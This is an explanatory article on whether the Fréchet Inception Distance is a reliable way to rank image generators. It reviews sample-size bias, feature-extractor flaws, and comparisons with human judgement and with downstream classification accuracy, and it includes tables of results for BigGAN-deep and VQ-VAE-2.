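# Testing whether the Fréchet Inception Distance can be trusted, using performance on a downstream task as the reference

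## What FID measures and what it would mean to trust it

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. A lower score is better, and two sets with identical statistics score zero. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID, though the paper was mostly about a method for training image generators. FID has since become the usual score for ranking them.

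A generator is a trained model that produces new images resembling the ones it learned from. Two kinds are relevant here, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN trains two networks against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish those images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until an image remains.

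Generated images can be used to train other models. Someone choosing a generator for that purpose would like to rely on FID, because computing it takes much less compute than training a new model on each candidate's output. Whether FID is a sound basis for that choice depends on what goes into the score.

### From images to a score

FID is computed from two sets of images, one of them generated. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images, which is still the standard number. Every image goes through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. FID uses the 2,048 numbers in the network's last pooling layer, just before the classification, instead of the final classification itself. These numbers are called features, and a network used this way is called a feature extractor. Each feature roughly measures how strongly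 some visual pattern is present.

The next step boils each set down to two objects. The mean is a list of 2,048 averages, one per feature. The covariance is a table of 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns: its diagonal holds each feature's variance, and every other entry records how far two features rise and fall together. Everything else about the images drops out. The formula is then

FID = ‖g − r‖² + Tr(G + R − 2(GR)^½)

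Here g and r are the mean lists of the generated and real sets, and G and R are their covariance tables. ‖g − r‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the mean lists. (GR)^½ is the matrix square root of GR, the table that gives GR when multiplied by itself, and Tr (the trace) is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal.

This is the squared Fréchet distance, also called the Wasserstein-2 distance, between two Gaussians (bell curves in many dimensions) with those means and covariances. Heusel and colleagues chose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance, which loosely means it assumes the least beyond those two. Inception features do not follow a Gaussian, as *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) points out, but the formula still gives a well-defined number.

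With a single feature, each table reduces to a single number. Maurice Fréchet worked out this case in 1957, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) goes through the derivation. The squared distance is the squared difference between the means, plus σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′, where σ and σ′ are the two standard deviations and ρ is the highest correlation the two quantities could have. For two bell curves ρ is 1, so the score is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

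FID can give the same score to generators with different flaws. If images are described by a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A narrow generator, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A shifted generator, with mean 0.707 and standard deviation 1, also scores about 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

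The two generators' images are not equally useful as training data. If the feature follows a bell curve, about 31% of real images have a value below −0.5, compared with only about 2% of the narrow generator's images and 11% of the shifted generator's. A classifier (a model that assigns each image to a class) trained on the narrow generator's images would see almost no examples from a range that contains nearly a third of real images. One trained on the shifted generator's images would see some, but might put its decision threshold in the wrong place. Which fault reduces accuracy more depends on the task, and neither does if the feature is irrelevant to it.

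Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, notes that swapping the real and generated sets does not change FID, so it cannot distinguish too little variety from too much. In the one-feature case, a generator with the right mean scores 0.25 whether its spread is 0.5 or 1.5.

### Bias from the number of images

Very different sets of images can share a mean and a covariance. Chen took 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception statistics came close to those of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7. A separate set of 512 real photographs had a worse FID of 58.6.

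No ordinary generator would produce Chen's noise, so the comparison is a stress test and doesn't predict how FID will behave in normal use. The second number is also strange, since real photographs measured against real photographs should score close to zero. These scored higher because 512 images are far too few.

To see why, take one feature again and a perfect generator, so that the true distance is zero. The average over n generated images misses the true mean by a small random amount, and the square of that error is 1/n on average. Since the formula squares the gap, an error in either direction raises the score. These errors add up across 2,048 features, and the covariance adds even more because it has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that for Gaussian data the worst-case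 bias of the standard estimate grows as d²/n, where d is the number of features. The result leaves constant factors open, so it does not give a recommended number of images, but d² is about 4.2 million for 2,048 features, far more than the usual 50,000 images. In their experiments, the standard estimate for some generators was still noticeably too high at 300,000 images.

The effect is large in practice. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) scored one face generator using different numbers of images. Its FID was 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 of each, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Repeat runs at the same size differed by only a few hundredths, so a score can have a small error bar and still be far too high.

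Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the FID measured on n samples is roughly the true score plus K/n, where K differs from one generator to the next. This excess can therefore change how generators rank. When they trained two GANs with identical architectures, the two swapped places as n changed, so using the same n for every generator does not make the ranking reliable. They propose computing FID at several sample sizes, plotting it against 1/n, and extending the line to 1/n = 0. The result can only be approximate, since *Demystifying MMD GANs* proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

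Bias reverses the ranking of two generators only when their biases differ by more than their true scores do, so a ranking is much more reliable when the gap between their scores is wide. Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that no comparison at a finite sample size is reliable therefore seems too strong.

Small differences in FID are also unreliable for other reasons. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got an FID of 3.69 instead of 5.30 for the same generator when they used a different software library's copy of Inception-v3. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that the code used to resize images beforehand can also change the score a great deal. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) found that retraining a diffusion-type model with a new random seed changed its FID 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same trained network.

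### Lowering FID without improving the images

More images and careful software would fix much of that, but they would not fix the features. Inception-v3 learned its features to tell ImageNet classes apart, and ImageNet has no class for a person or a face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which regions of generated face pictures most influenced FID and found that they were mostly outside the face. These regions matched the object whose class Inception-v3 rated most likely, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. If incidental classes affect FID that much, then matching their frequencies in the real images should lower FID even when the faces look no better.

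To test this, they used StyleGAN2, a GAN, trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. They kept the generator fixed and changed only which of its images they compared with the real ones. They ran 50,000 real photographs through Inception-v3 and counted how many it assigned to each class. Then they drew generated faces, discarding any whose class had already reached its count from the real photographs. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, a drop of 11.3%.

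As a check, they recomputed the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images to captions rather than to classify ImageNet images. The CLIP-based distance barely changed, from 2.76 to 2.74.

In a second version, they generated 250,000 faces, gave each one a weight, and adjusted the weights to push FID as low as possible. They then drew 50,000 faces, using the weights as probabilities. FID fell 66.4% to 1.78, while the CLIP distance fell 4.3%. Visible flaws were about as common among the highest-weighted faces as among the lowest-weighted. The same procedure cut FID by between 42% and 72% on four other datasets (cats, cars, places and dogs). A reduction in FID that large would normally count as a breakthrough, and the improvement should have been visible in the pictures.

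Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also give evidence that the CLIP distance responds to real improvements. On faces, Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose discriminator builds on a network trained on ImageNet, reached about the same FID as StyleGAN2 but produced more distorted images, which shows that the problem with FID can arise by accident. The CLIP distance was much better for StyleGAN2.

In their view, FID is still useful because very high values reliably indicate failed training, and it works well for following a single training run. It is risky for comparing generators that differ in architecture or training, which is what most people want a ranking for.

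### Three claims behind one word

"FID is trustworthy" can mean at least three things. The evidence so far is more relevant to some of them than to others, so it doesn't show that nobody should trust FID.

Trusting FID can mean believing that the reported number is a good estimate of a distance between two distributions. Sample-size bias is evidence against this. The reweighted faces are not, or not obviously, because the chosen set did lie closer to the real photographs in Inception features, and the lower FID reflected that. Chen's noise is evidence against it only if one expects FID to compare whole distributions, but it was built to compare means and covariances.

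It can also mean that FID agrees with what people see. The reweighted faces are strong evidence against that, and there is more. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5 with between 15 and 50 denoising steps. More steps generally gave better pictures according to ImageReward, an automatic measure that they used as a stand-in for perceived quality. FID improved along with ImageReward when the real set consisted of faces. It got worse when the real set was ImageNet or one of two other collections of varied scenes, COCO and Flickr30K. At the top of the rankings the score has stopped making sense as a measure of realism: as Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report, real ImageNet validation photographs score 1.68 against the training photographs, many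 recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, and one that they trained to minimise FID directly scores 0.72. People can still tell the generated images from real ones. (Studies that put the images in front of human raters are a separate body of evidence.)

Trusting FID can also mean believing that it predicts how useful the images are for some task. Lee and Pak observe that researchers assume this when they rely on FID. None of the experiments above tested this assumption. Nobody trained a classifier on the reweighted faces to see whether it did better or worse.

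If one claim fails, the others may still hold. For example, a biased estimate may still rank generators correctly. People mostly judge pictures one at a time, so they could easily miss that a generator leaves out a third of the variety in the real data, but a classifier trained on its output would perform worse. A smeared background, on the other hand, looks bad to people but may not affect the classifier's performance.

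### Turning usefulness into a test

A downstream task is the job that the generated images are meant to help with. It might be classification, segmentation (labeling every pixel), or object detection (finding objects and drawing boxes around them). To measure how useful the images are, a researcher trains a model for the task on images from one generator, then records how well it performs on real images.

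Those real images have to form a held-out test set that neither the generator nor the task model was trained on. Otherwise a generator that had memorised the test images could reproduce them in the task model's training data, and the result would measure copying.

Doing this for several generators gives an FID and a task score for each. Correlation measures how closely the two move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ordinary (Pearson) version measures how well a straight line fits the points. Rank correlation compares only the order of the generators, which suits someone who wants to know which one to pick. Because a lower FID is better and a higher accuracy is better, perfect agreement gives −1 unless the researcher flips a sign. The examples below assume a flipped sign.

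Suppose FID ranks four generators A, B, C, D from best to worst, and accuracy on the task ranks them B, A, C, D. Kendall's tau is calculated from the six possible pairs of generators. Five pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the difference d between each generator's two ranks, in the formula 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is now the number of generators. The squared differences sum to 2, so rho is 0.8. Both figures would be the same if C and D had swapped instead of A and B, but only the swap of A and B would lead someone who trusted FID to choose the wrong generator.

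A rank correlation can sound high even when the two rankings differ considerably. Dufour and colleagues ranked 25 networks, identical except for their random seeds, by FID. They ranked them again after tuning guidance, a sampling setting that trades variety against fidelity, separately for each network and sampling seed. Spearman's rho between the two rankings was 0.73, but eight of the 25 networks moved by five places or more.

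## Choosing the reference: human judgement, known errors or a downstream task

A rank correlation requires a second ranking to compare with FID's, and the source of that ranking largely determines what the test can prove. The easiest source is another automatic metric, since evaluation software already includes several and running one more takes minutes. But many of these metrics start from the same features as FID, which makes them poor references for testing it.

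### Why agreement between metrics proves little

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares two sets of images with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images' features are, so it doesn't reduce each set to a mean and a covariance as FID does. But it uses the same Inception-v3 features. If Inception-v3 responds to seat belts and bow ties more than to faces, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found, both metrics have that problem, and they can agree perfectly while both are wrong. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) noted that the rank correlation between FID and KID is extremely high.

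In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) built a dataset whose true distribution they knew, so they could test whether metrics that agreed with each other were also right. Kendall's tau between KID and Clean FID (FID with a standardised way of resizing images) was 0.97, so the two metrics ordered fewer than 2% of pairs of generators differently. Against the true ranking, tau was only 0.78 for KID and 0.79 for Clean FID, so each metric ordered about one pair in ten wrongly. Judging the metrics by their agreement alone would therefore have greatly overstated their accuracy. The same doubt applies when more metrics agree, as seven did closely on generated retinal images.

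Using different features helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues compute distances with six feature extractors, divide each by the distance for real validation images, and average the results, so that one network's failure to detect a difference has less effect on the score. They still don't regard this score as a replacement for human evaluation.

Disagreement between metrics is also hard to interpret. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) varied the guidance setting of MeanFlow, a generator that needs only one or a few steps. The setting with the lowest FID also lowered PickScore, the output of a network trained to predict which images people prefer. The paper concludes that choosing by FID alone favours images that people would rate lower. But no people rated images in that comparison, and PickScore may also overlook some aspects of image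 quality.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, distinguish metrics that measure something of direct practical interest from proxies, which are useful only because they correlate with something harder to measure. Anyone who uses FID to choose training data is treating it as a proxy. Validating a proxy requires either a measurement of the quantity it stands in for or a case where the right answer is already known. Human judgement, known errors and downstream tasks can each provide one of these.

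### Human judgement

People can judge whether a picture looks real without a feature extractor. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports what was then the largest experiment on such judgements. It covered 41 generators trained on four datasets: CIFAR10 (tiny pictures of ten kinds of object), ImageNet, the FFHQ faces, and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses, each judging whether a single image was real or generated. The human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so it is higher for better generators.

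Outside CIFAR10, FID did not correlate strongly with the human error rate. Diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except faces, where they tied with GANs. Yet GANs often had the lower FID.

Stein and colleagues counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.5 in size and statistically significant at the 5% level. They had 13 generators for CIFAR10 but only eight for bedrooms. A correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant with 13 generators, and about 0.71 with eight. FID met the standard on CIFAR10, where it was easiest to meet, but a correlation of 0.6 on bedrooms would not have counted as strong. Stein and colleagues had also picked the version of each generator with the lowest FID, which narrows the range of scores and may weaken any correlation.

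Small numbers can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was much better for the same generators when Stein and colleagues replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They also found that the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance ranked generators almost identically, whichever network they used to extract the features. This suggests that the features are the main problem, more than the distance formula.

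A bigger limitation is that the participants judged only realism. FID also penalises a lack of variety, so its scores can differ from human judgements without being wrong.

Stein and colleagues tested this objection by measuring the variety within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN matched the variety of the real images less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID. Lack of variety therefore doesn't explain why FID ranks diffusion models so low. This check is less independent than the human evaluation, because it used the DINOv2 features that they go on to recommend. They also found that people don't mistake unusual images for fake ones.

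Stein and colleagues compared images that the diffusion model DiT generated with weak and with strong guidance. Strong guidance fooled more people but produced less variety within each class. The strongly guided images therefore rank higher by human judgement, but the weakly guided ones might be better training data for a classifier. The study did not train a classifier to test this.

The same ambiguity affects what *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) calls sign reversal, where individual images get better as guidance increases but FID gets worse. The paper treats this as a defect in FID, but guidance also reduces variety, so part of the increase in FID may be justified. This defence of FID is weaker when the improvement comes from extra sampling steps, as in Lee and Pak's experiments, because extra steps don't obviously reduce variety.

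### Expert judgement of medical images

Medical images are harder to judge, because a layperson can't tell a plausible liver scan from an implausible one. In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2024) trained 16 StyleGAN2 models, four on each of four datasets: chest X-rays, liver CT scans, brain MRI and heart MRI. The four models for a dataset differed only in how training altered the images to make up for scarce data. For each model, five specialists with medical degrees looked at ten real and ten generated images, labelled each one real or generated, and rated its realism from 1 to 3.

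Woodland and colleagues found that distances based on ImageNet-trained networks ranked the models more reliably than distances based on networks trained on medical images, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. The ImageNet-based distances mostly ranked the models consistently and in line with the specialists. For chest X-rays, they gave the same order as three radiologists who had looked at 35 images per model. Distances based on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million medical scans, ranked the models erratically. On liver CT, they gave one of the worst scores to the model that the specialists had rated most realistic.

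The statistical support is weaker than Woodland and colleagues suggest. Their main correlation, between the specialists' ratings and a distance based on an ImageNet-trained network called SwAV, was 0.475 with a p-value of 0.064. They call this significant, although they had set the threshold at 0.05.

The human ranking also depended on what the specialists were asked. On brain MRI, the model whose images most often passed as real was not the one with the best realism ratings relative to real scans. Kendall's tau between these two rankings of the four models is 0. FID's tau is 0.67 with the first ranking and −0.33 with the second, so a researcher could report agreement or disagreement with the same five specialists. The differences between these models were small, and each specialist saw only ten generated images from each. On chest X-rays, the specialists rated the best model's images slightly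 more realistic than the real ones, and once generated images reach that level, human judgement is of little use for deciding which generator is better.

Later researchers have mostly reused Stein and colleagues' data instead of collecting new judgements. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) reports correlations above 0.8 between its two new metrics and the 2023 human error rates on every dataset except faces, where it found no significant correlation. It notes that the DINOv2 distance had also failed on faces. *GICDM* (2026) used the same error rates to test a correction to distance-based metrics. Reusing the data makes results comparable, but all of these metrics have been tested on the same 41 generators, none newer than 2023. A metric could match human judgement on those generators but not on current ones.

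### Damaging images on purpose

A researcher who uses known errors as the reference doesn't need people to judge which images are worse. The researcher can, for example, damage real images in a controlled way and check whether the metric's score changes.

*WaiT for the Signal* (2026) combined this with human judgement. It used PIPAL, a benchmark with 116 groups of distorted images and about 1.13 million human judgements, and computed a variant of FID for each group. The variant's correlation with the average human score was 0.695, or 0.656 by rank. FID did worse in Stein and colleagues' study on datasets other than CIFAR10, but the task there was different. PIPAL's distortions include blur, noise and GAN artefacts, and a metric that detects these well may still be unable to rank good generators. The 2026 study also scored each picture separately, so it did not test variety.

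Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, applied more specific damage to brain scans. In one experiment they blurred only the edge of each tumour, at three strengths. The position of that edge matters for surgery and radiotherapy, but FID and nearly all the other metrics they tried barely changed.

The downstream task was outlining tumours with a segmentation network. The network's estimated score fell from 0.948 on undamaged scans to 0.932, 0.893 and 0.845 as the blur increased. Distorting the brightness inside the tumour reduced the score to 0.881 at the lowest. FID hardly changed in either case, probably because a tumour's edge takes up a small part of the picture and the Inception features that FID uses are averages over the whole picture.

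FID also failed to reflect how much different kinds of image damage harmed segmentation. It rose sharply with both Gaussian noise and Rician noise, the kind that MRI scanners produce. On scans of blood vessels, the segmentation score fell from 0.907 to about 0.80 with the strongest Gaussian noise, but to 0.451 with the strongest Rician noise.

The segmentation test also missed some defects. Deo and colleagues removed every scan that lacked a particular brain artery, about 20% of the collection, to imitate a generator that leaves out a rare anatomy. The segmentation score fell only from 0.907 to 0.904. It also hardly changed when they replaced up to 45% of the scans with copies from a training set, or when they gave brain tissue a physically implausible contrast. FID improved after the first two changes, when it should have worsened.

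Deo and colleagues used an unusual downstream test for these results. They ran an existing segmentation network on the damaged or generated images, without training any network on them. They then used a second network to predict the first one's Dice score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one. A segmentation network that is already trained handles each scan separately, so removing a rare anatomy from the collection can't make it worse at the scans that remain. A network trained on the reduced collection might well fail on patients with the missing anatomy. The failure to detect lost variety is therefore a limitation of this design, not of downstream tasks in general.

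The second network also adds uncertainty, because its output may change with blur itself as well as with worse outlines. Some substitute was necessary for the generated scans, which have no true outlines. The damaged tumour scans did have them, and measuring directly against those outlines would have been stronger evidence.

### Building data with a known distribution

Deliberately damaging images shows whether a metric responds to a particular fault, but real generators have many faults at once. To rank generators correctly, a researcher needs to know the distribution the generators are meant to match, and nobody knows that distribution for photographs.

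Betzalel and colleagues got around this by treating another model's output as the real data. Image-GPT generates an image one pixel at a time and gives an exact probability for any image. They drew 100,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels from it and trained six generators of various sizes on 70,000 of them, saving a copy of each generator every five passes through the data. They chose types of generator for which they could also compute or closely estimate the probability of an image.

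This let them estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the generator's probability, averaged over images from the true distribution. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it grows quickly if the generator gives very low probability to images that occur.

Kendall's tau between FID and the KL divergence was 0.70, which means FID put about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Chong and Forsyth's version of FID, which extrapolates to infinitely many images, reached 0.81, so the bias from using finitely many images probably accounts for some of the error. FID was least reliable among the good generators, where it could change a lot while the KL divergence hardly changed.

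A tau of 0.70 is respectable and some of the better evidence in FID's favour. But many of the pairs were the same generator at different stages of training, which is the use that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues thought FID suited best. The method also excludes GANs and diffusion models, because it needs generators that give usable probabilities, so it can't test the comparison on which Stein and colleagues found FID most misleading.

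Räisä and colleagues used much simpler data, such as bell curves and uniform distributions on cubes and spheres. They tested six pairs of metrics, each with one metric for fidelity (how realistic the generated samples are) and one for diversity (how much of the real distribution they cover). Every metric failed many of the checks. They did not test FID, but its formula can be applied to their mode-collapse check, in which the real data form two separate clusters and the generated data form one wide cluster covering both. If the two sets have the same mean and covariance, the Fréchet distance between them is zero, however many generated samples fall in the empty space between the real clusters.

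One objection to testing metrics on toy data, such as two bell curves, is that real images are far more complex. Räisä and colleagues reply that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That seems right, but it only supports negative conclusions, since a metric that passes a toy test may still fail on photographs. Even a fault found in a toy test matters only if it also occurs in practice and does harm. Tests with known errors can't measure that harm, because it depends on what the images are used for.

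### The argument for a downstream task

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, illustrate this with speech. A model used for speech recognition has to cover every way people might say a word, including through a bad microphone. A model used for speech synthesis only has to sound natural, so it can leave out most of those ways, even though the same omission would make it unsuitable for recognition.

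Their alternative is to measure performance on a task directly. Write p(x, y) for the joint distribution of real images x and labels y, meaning how often each image occurs together with each label, and q(x, y) for the generated version. The argument then has three steps:

1. If q is the same as p, a training set of a given size is exactly as likely to come from the generator as from the real world.
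2. The same training procedure will therefore produce equally good classifiers on average, whichever source supplies the data.
3. So if classifiers trained on generated data do worse on real test images, by more than chance would explain, q must differ from p.

Using downstream task performance as the reference doesn't depend on a feature extractor or on the shape of the distributions, and it works for segmentation and detection as well as classification. The comparison requires the same number of images and the same training procedure for both image sets, and enough repeat runs to rule out chance as the cause of any difference.

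Labels are essential to the argument. Suppose a generator makes perfect pictures of cats and dogs but swaps the two labels. A classifier trained on its output would get nearly every cat and dog wrong. The standard FID would still be as good as it could be, because it pools all the images and ignores their labels, and improving the feature extractor would not change that.

The traditional objection to using a downstream task was that it took too much time and money. Ravuri and Vinyals reported in 2019 that computing one ImageNet score on rented hardware took either ten hours and about $15 or 45 minutes and about $85. Räisä and colleagues point out that a proxy is worthwhile only if the target is impractical to measure. Someone choosing among five finished generators can often train five classifiers instead of relying on FID. A trustworthy FID would be most valuable to someone comparing hundreds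 of settings or checkpoints (copies of a generator saved during training).

### Why the argument doesn't run backwards

A gap in performance means that the distributions differ, but they can also differ when there is no gap. Ravuri and Vinyals give three examples of this.

In the first, a generator produces a perfect sample half the time and obvious noise the other half, in every class alike. For any real image x, the probability that the generator produces it is half of what it should be, both within its class and overall. A classifier in effect uses the ratio of these two numbers to work out the label:

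q(y | x) = q(x | y) p(y) / q(x) = ½ p(x | y) p(y) / ½ p(x) = p(y | x)

The halves cancel, so the noise doesn't change what the classifier should predict for real images. With a limited training set, the classifier would still lose a little accuracy because it gets only half as many useful examples. FID would be terrible, which would correctly reflect the difference between the generated and real distributions.

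The second generator has memorised its training set and reproduces it, so a classifier trained on the copies does as well as one trained on the originals. Testing the classifier on held-out images doesn't reveal the copying, because the generator never copied those images. FID doesn't reveal it either, as Ravuri and Vinyals note and the copied brain scans showed. Stein and colleagues found exact copies from most of their generators on CIFAR10 but no conclusive evidence of any on the three larger datasets, so the risk is greatest when the training set is small. A better test here is to train the classifier on the real and generated images together, because copies add nothing new to the originals.

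The third counterexample concerns the use of accuracy as the score. Suppose the correct class of every image is certain, but flawed training data leave a classifier only 51% confident in it. The classifier still scores 100%, because accuracy counts only the top choice. A score that also uses the classifier's probabilities, such as the Brier score, would reflect its low confidence. Ravuri and Vinyals tried such a score and found little practical benefit.

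All three can make a flawed generator look good. They mattered little in the original experiments, where classifiers trained on generated images performed much worse than those trained on real ones. They would matter more for a generator that nearly matched real data.

Performance on a task therefore measures directly how useful the images are for that task, but only indirectly how well the two distributions match. Results on one task may also not carry over to another. Some researchers use several references for this reason. For example, *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) compares FID with both human ratings and segmentation performance on satellite images.

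When FID and a task disagree, FID may be a poor measure of the images, as with the reweighted faces, or the two may be measuring different things, as with the separable noise and the swapped labels. Someone who only wants to choose training data can ignore the distinction, because following FID leads to the wrong generator in either case. It matters for repairing FID, because better features might fix the first kind of disagreement but can't make a distance between sets of unlabelled images measure whether the labels are right.

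## Testing FID by training on generated images alone

The simplest way to measure how useful generated images are is to train a model on nothing else. For classification, this replacement test has five steps:

1. For every image in the real training set, generate one image of the same class. The generated set then has the same size and class balance as the real one.
2. Train a standard classifier on the generated set.
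3. Measure its accuracy on held-out real images.
4. Do the same for each generator, with the same type of classifier and the same training procedure.
5. Rank the generators by accuracy and compare this ranking with FID's.

Ravuri and Vinyals call the accuracy in step 3 the Classification Accuracy Score (CAS). They count at least four groups that had independently come up with the test before them.

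A classifier trained on the real images shows how much accuracy was achievable. Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, divide the generated-only score by this real-data score, so 1 means the generated images worked as well as the real ones. Dividing doesn't change the ranking on a single dataset, but it makes results easier to compare across datasets of different difficulty.

In private image synthesis, training on generated images alone is the intended use as well as a test. The field aims to produce images that reveal very little about any individual in the original data, so that others can train on them instead. According to *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025), FID and generated-only accuracy are the field's two most widely used metrics, but a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

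### BigGAN-deep against VQ-VAE-2

Ravuri and Vinyals ran the test on ImageNet with three generators: BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN of the time; VQ-VAE-2, which compresses each image into a grid of codes and learns to predict the codes; and a Hierarchical Autoregressive Model (HAM), which also builds an image by predicting it piece by piece. The classifier was ResNet-50, a standard image network. They measured its top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which its first choice is right.

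| Training images | Size in pixels | FID | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 256 × 256 | 2.47 | 73.09% |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 38.05 | 54.83% |
| Real | 128 × 128 | 1.61 | 68.82% |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 4.22 | 40.64% |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 46.05 | 54.05% |

At both image sizes, the generator with the better FID produced images that were worse for training a classifier. At 256 pixels, VQ-VAE-2's FID was more than three times as high as BigGAN-deep's, but a classifier trained on its images was 12 points more accurate. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because accuracy moved by no more than about 0.4 points when Ravuri and Vinyals changed the hardware and the number of images per training step.

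The task should also have suited FID, since classifying ImageNet photographs is what Inception-v3 learned to do.

The accuracy for each class shows where BigGAN-deep failed. The classifier trained on its images got every real test image wrong in four classes (balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula). The classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images had no such class, and it was more accurate than BigGAN-deep's on 87.6% of the classes. FID can't easily be broken down by class, because ImageNet has only about 1,000 training images per class and FID is badly biased with so few.

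Ravuri and Vinyals then compressed the ImageNet training photographs with VQ-VAE-2, restored them, and trained a classifier on the restored versions. These look nearly identical to the originals, but their FID was 8.69, compared with 2.47 for the originals. BigGAN-deep, at another of its settings, had a better (lower) FID of 7.42. The classifier trained on the restored photographs reached 69.90% accuracy, while the one trained on BigGAN-deep's images at that setting reached 39.07%.

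*Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (2019) attributes the penalty to the Inception network's high sensitivity to slight blur and other small changes that compression introduces. The missing detail also affects the replacement test, though much less, because a classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's images is trained without fine detail but tested on real photographs that contain it. When the VQ-VAE-2 team compressed and restored the test photographs too, the same classifier's accuracy rose from 54.83% to 58.74%. Part of FID's penalty is therefore fair, since the classifier loses about four points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the penalty is far larger than that loss justifies.

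These results come from only two comparisons between different kinds of generator, both involving BigGAN-deep, so they don't show that GANs always make poor training data. On CIFAR-10, Ravuri and Vinyals got 76.35% accuracy by training on images from one GAN and 71.87% with another, but 64.02% with PixelCNN, a model that predicts images pixel by pixel.

### Where FID and accuracy agreed

FID had done much better a year earlier, in *How good is my GAN?* (Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari, 2018), which ran the same test under the name GAN-train. On CIFAR-10, FID and accuracy ranked all five generators in the same order, from SNGAN (FID 11.8, accuracy 82.2%) down to PixelCNN++ (FID 119.5, accuracy 34.0%). PixelCNN++ was so far behind that almost any metric would have ranked it last, but FID also correctly ordered three GANs whose scores lay between 11.8 and 15.0, which is harder.

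The agreement weakened on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of ten. SNGAN and the larger of two versions of another GAN, WGAN-GP, both had an FID of 15.6, but classifiers trained on their images reached 45.0% and 26.7% accuracy, respectively. The four GANs ranked in the same order when Shmelkov and colleagues used random forests, a very different type of classifier, so the gap was not specific to one network.

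Part of the gap probably comes from generated images that don't match their labels. Shmelkov and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training a classifier on real images and applying it to generated ones. It assigned 59.4% of SNGAN's images to the class they were supposed to show, but only 40.4% of WGAN-GP's. FID doesn't use labels, so it misses these errors.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) shows more cleanly that label errors barely affect FID. It trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with increasing numbers of wrong labels. With as many wrong labels as right ones, FID rose only from 3.49 to 3.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.38 to 6.28 on CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy fell, which the paper attributes mainly to images that no longer matched their labels.

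### One GAN at eight settings

Generators differ from one another in many ways at once, so Ravuri and Vinyals also tested a single generator, BigGAN-deep, while changing only its truncation value. Truncation means redrawing any of the generator's random input numbers that fall too far from zero. A low truncation value allows only numbers near zero, which gives better-looking images with less variety.

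| Truncation value | FID | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20.75 | 5.11% |
| 0.42 | 15.93 | 13.30% |
| 0.50 | 14.37 | 15.66% |
| 0.60 | 12.41 | 25.51% |
| 0.80 | 9.24 | 32.88% |
| 1.00 | 7.42 | 39.07% |
| 1.50 | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| 2.00 | 28.67 | 40.98% |

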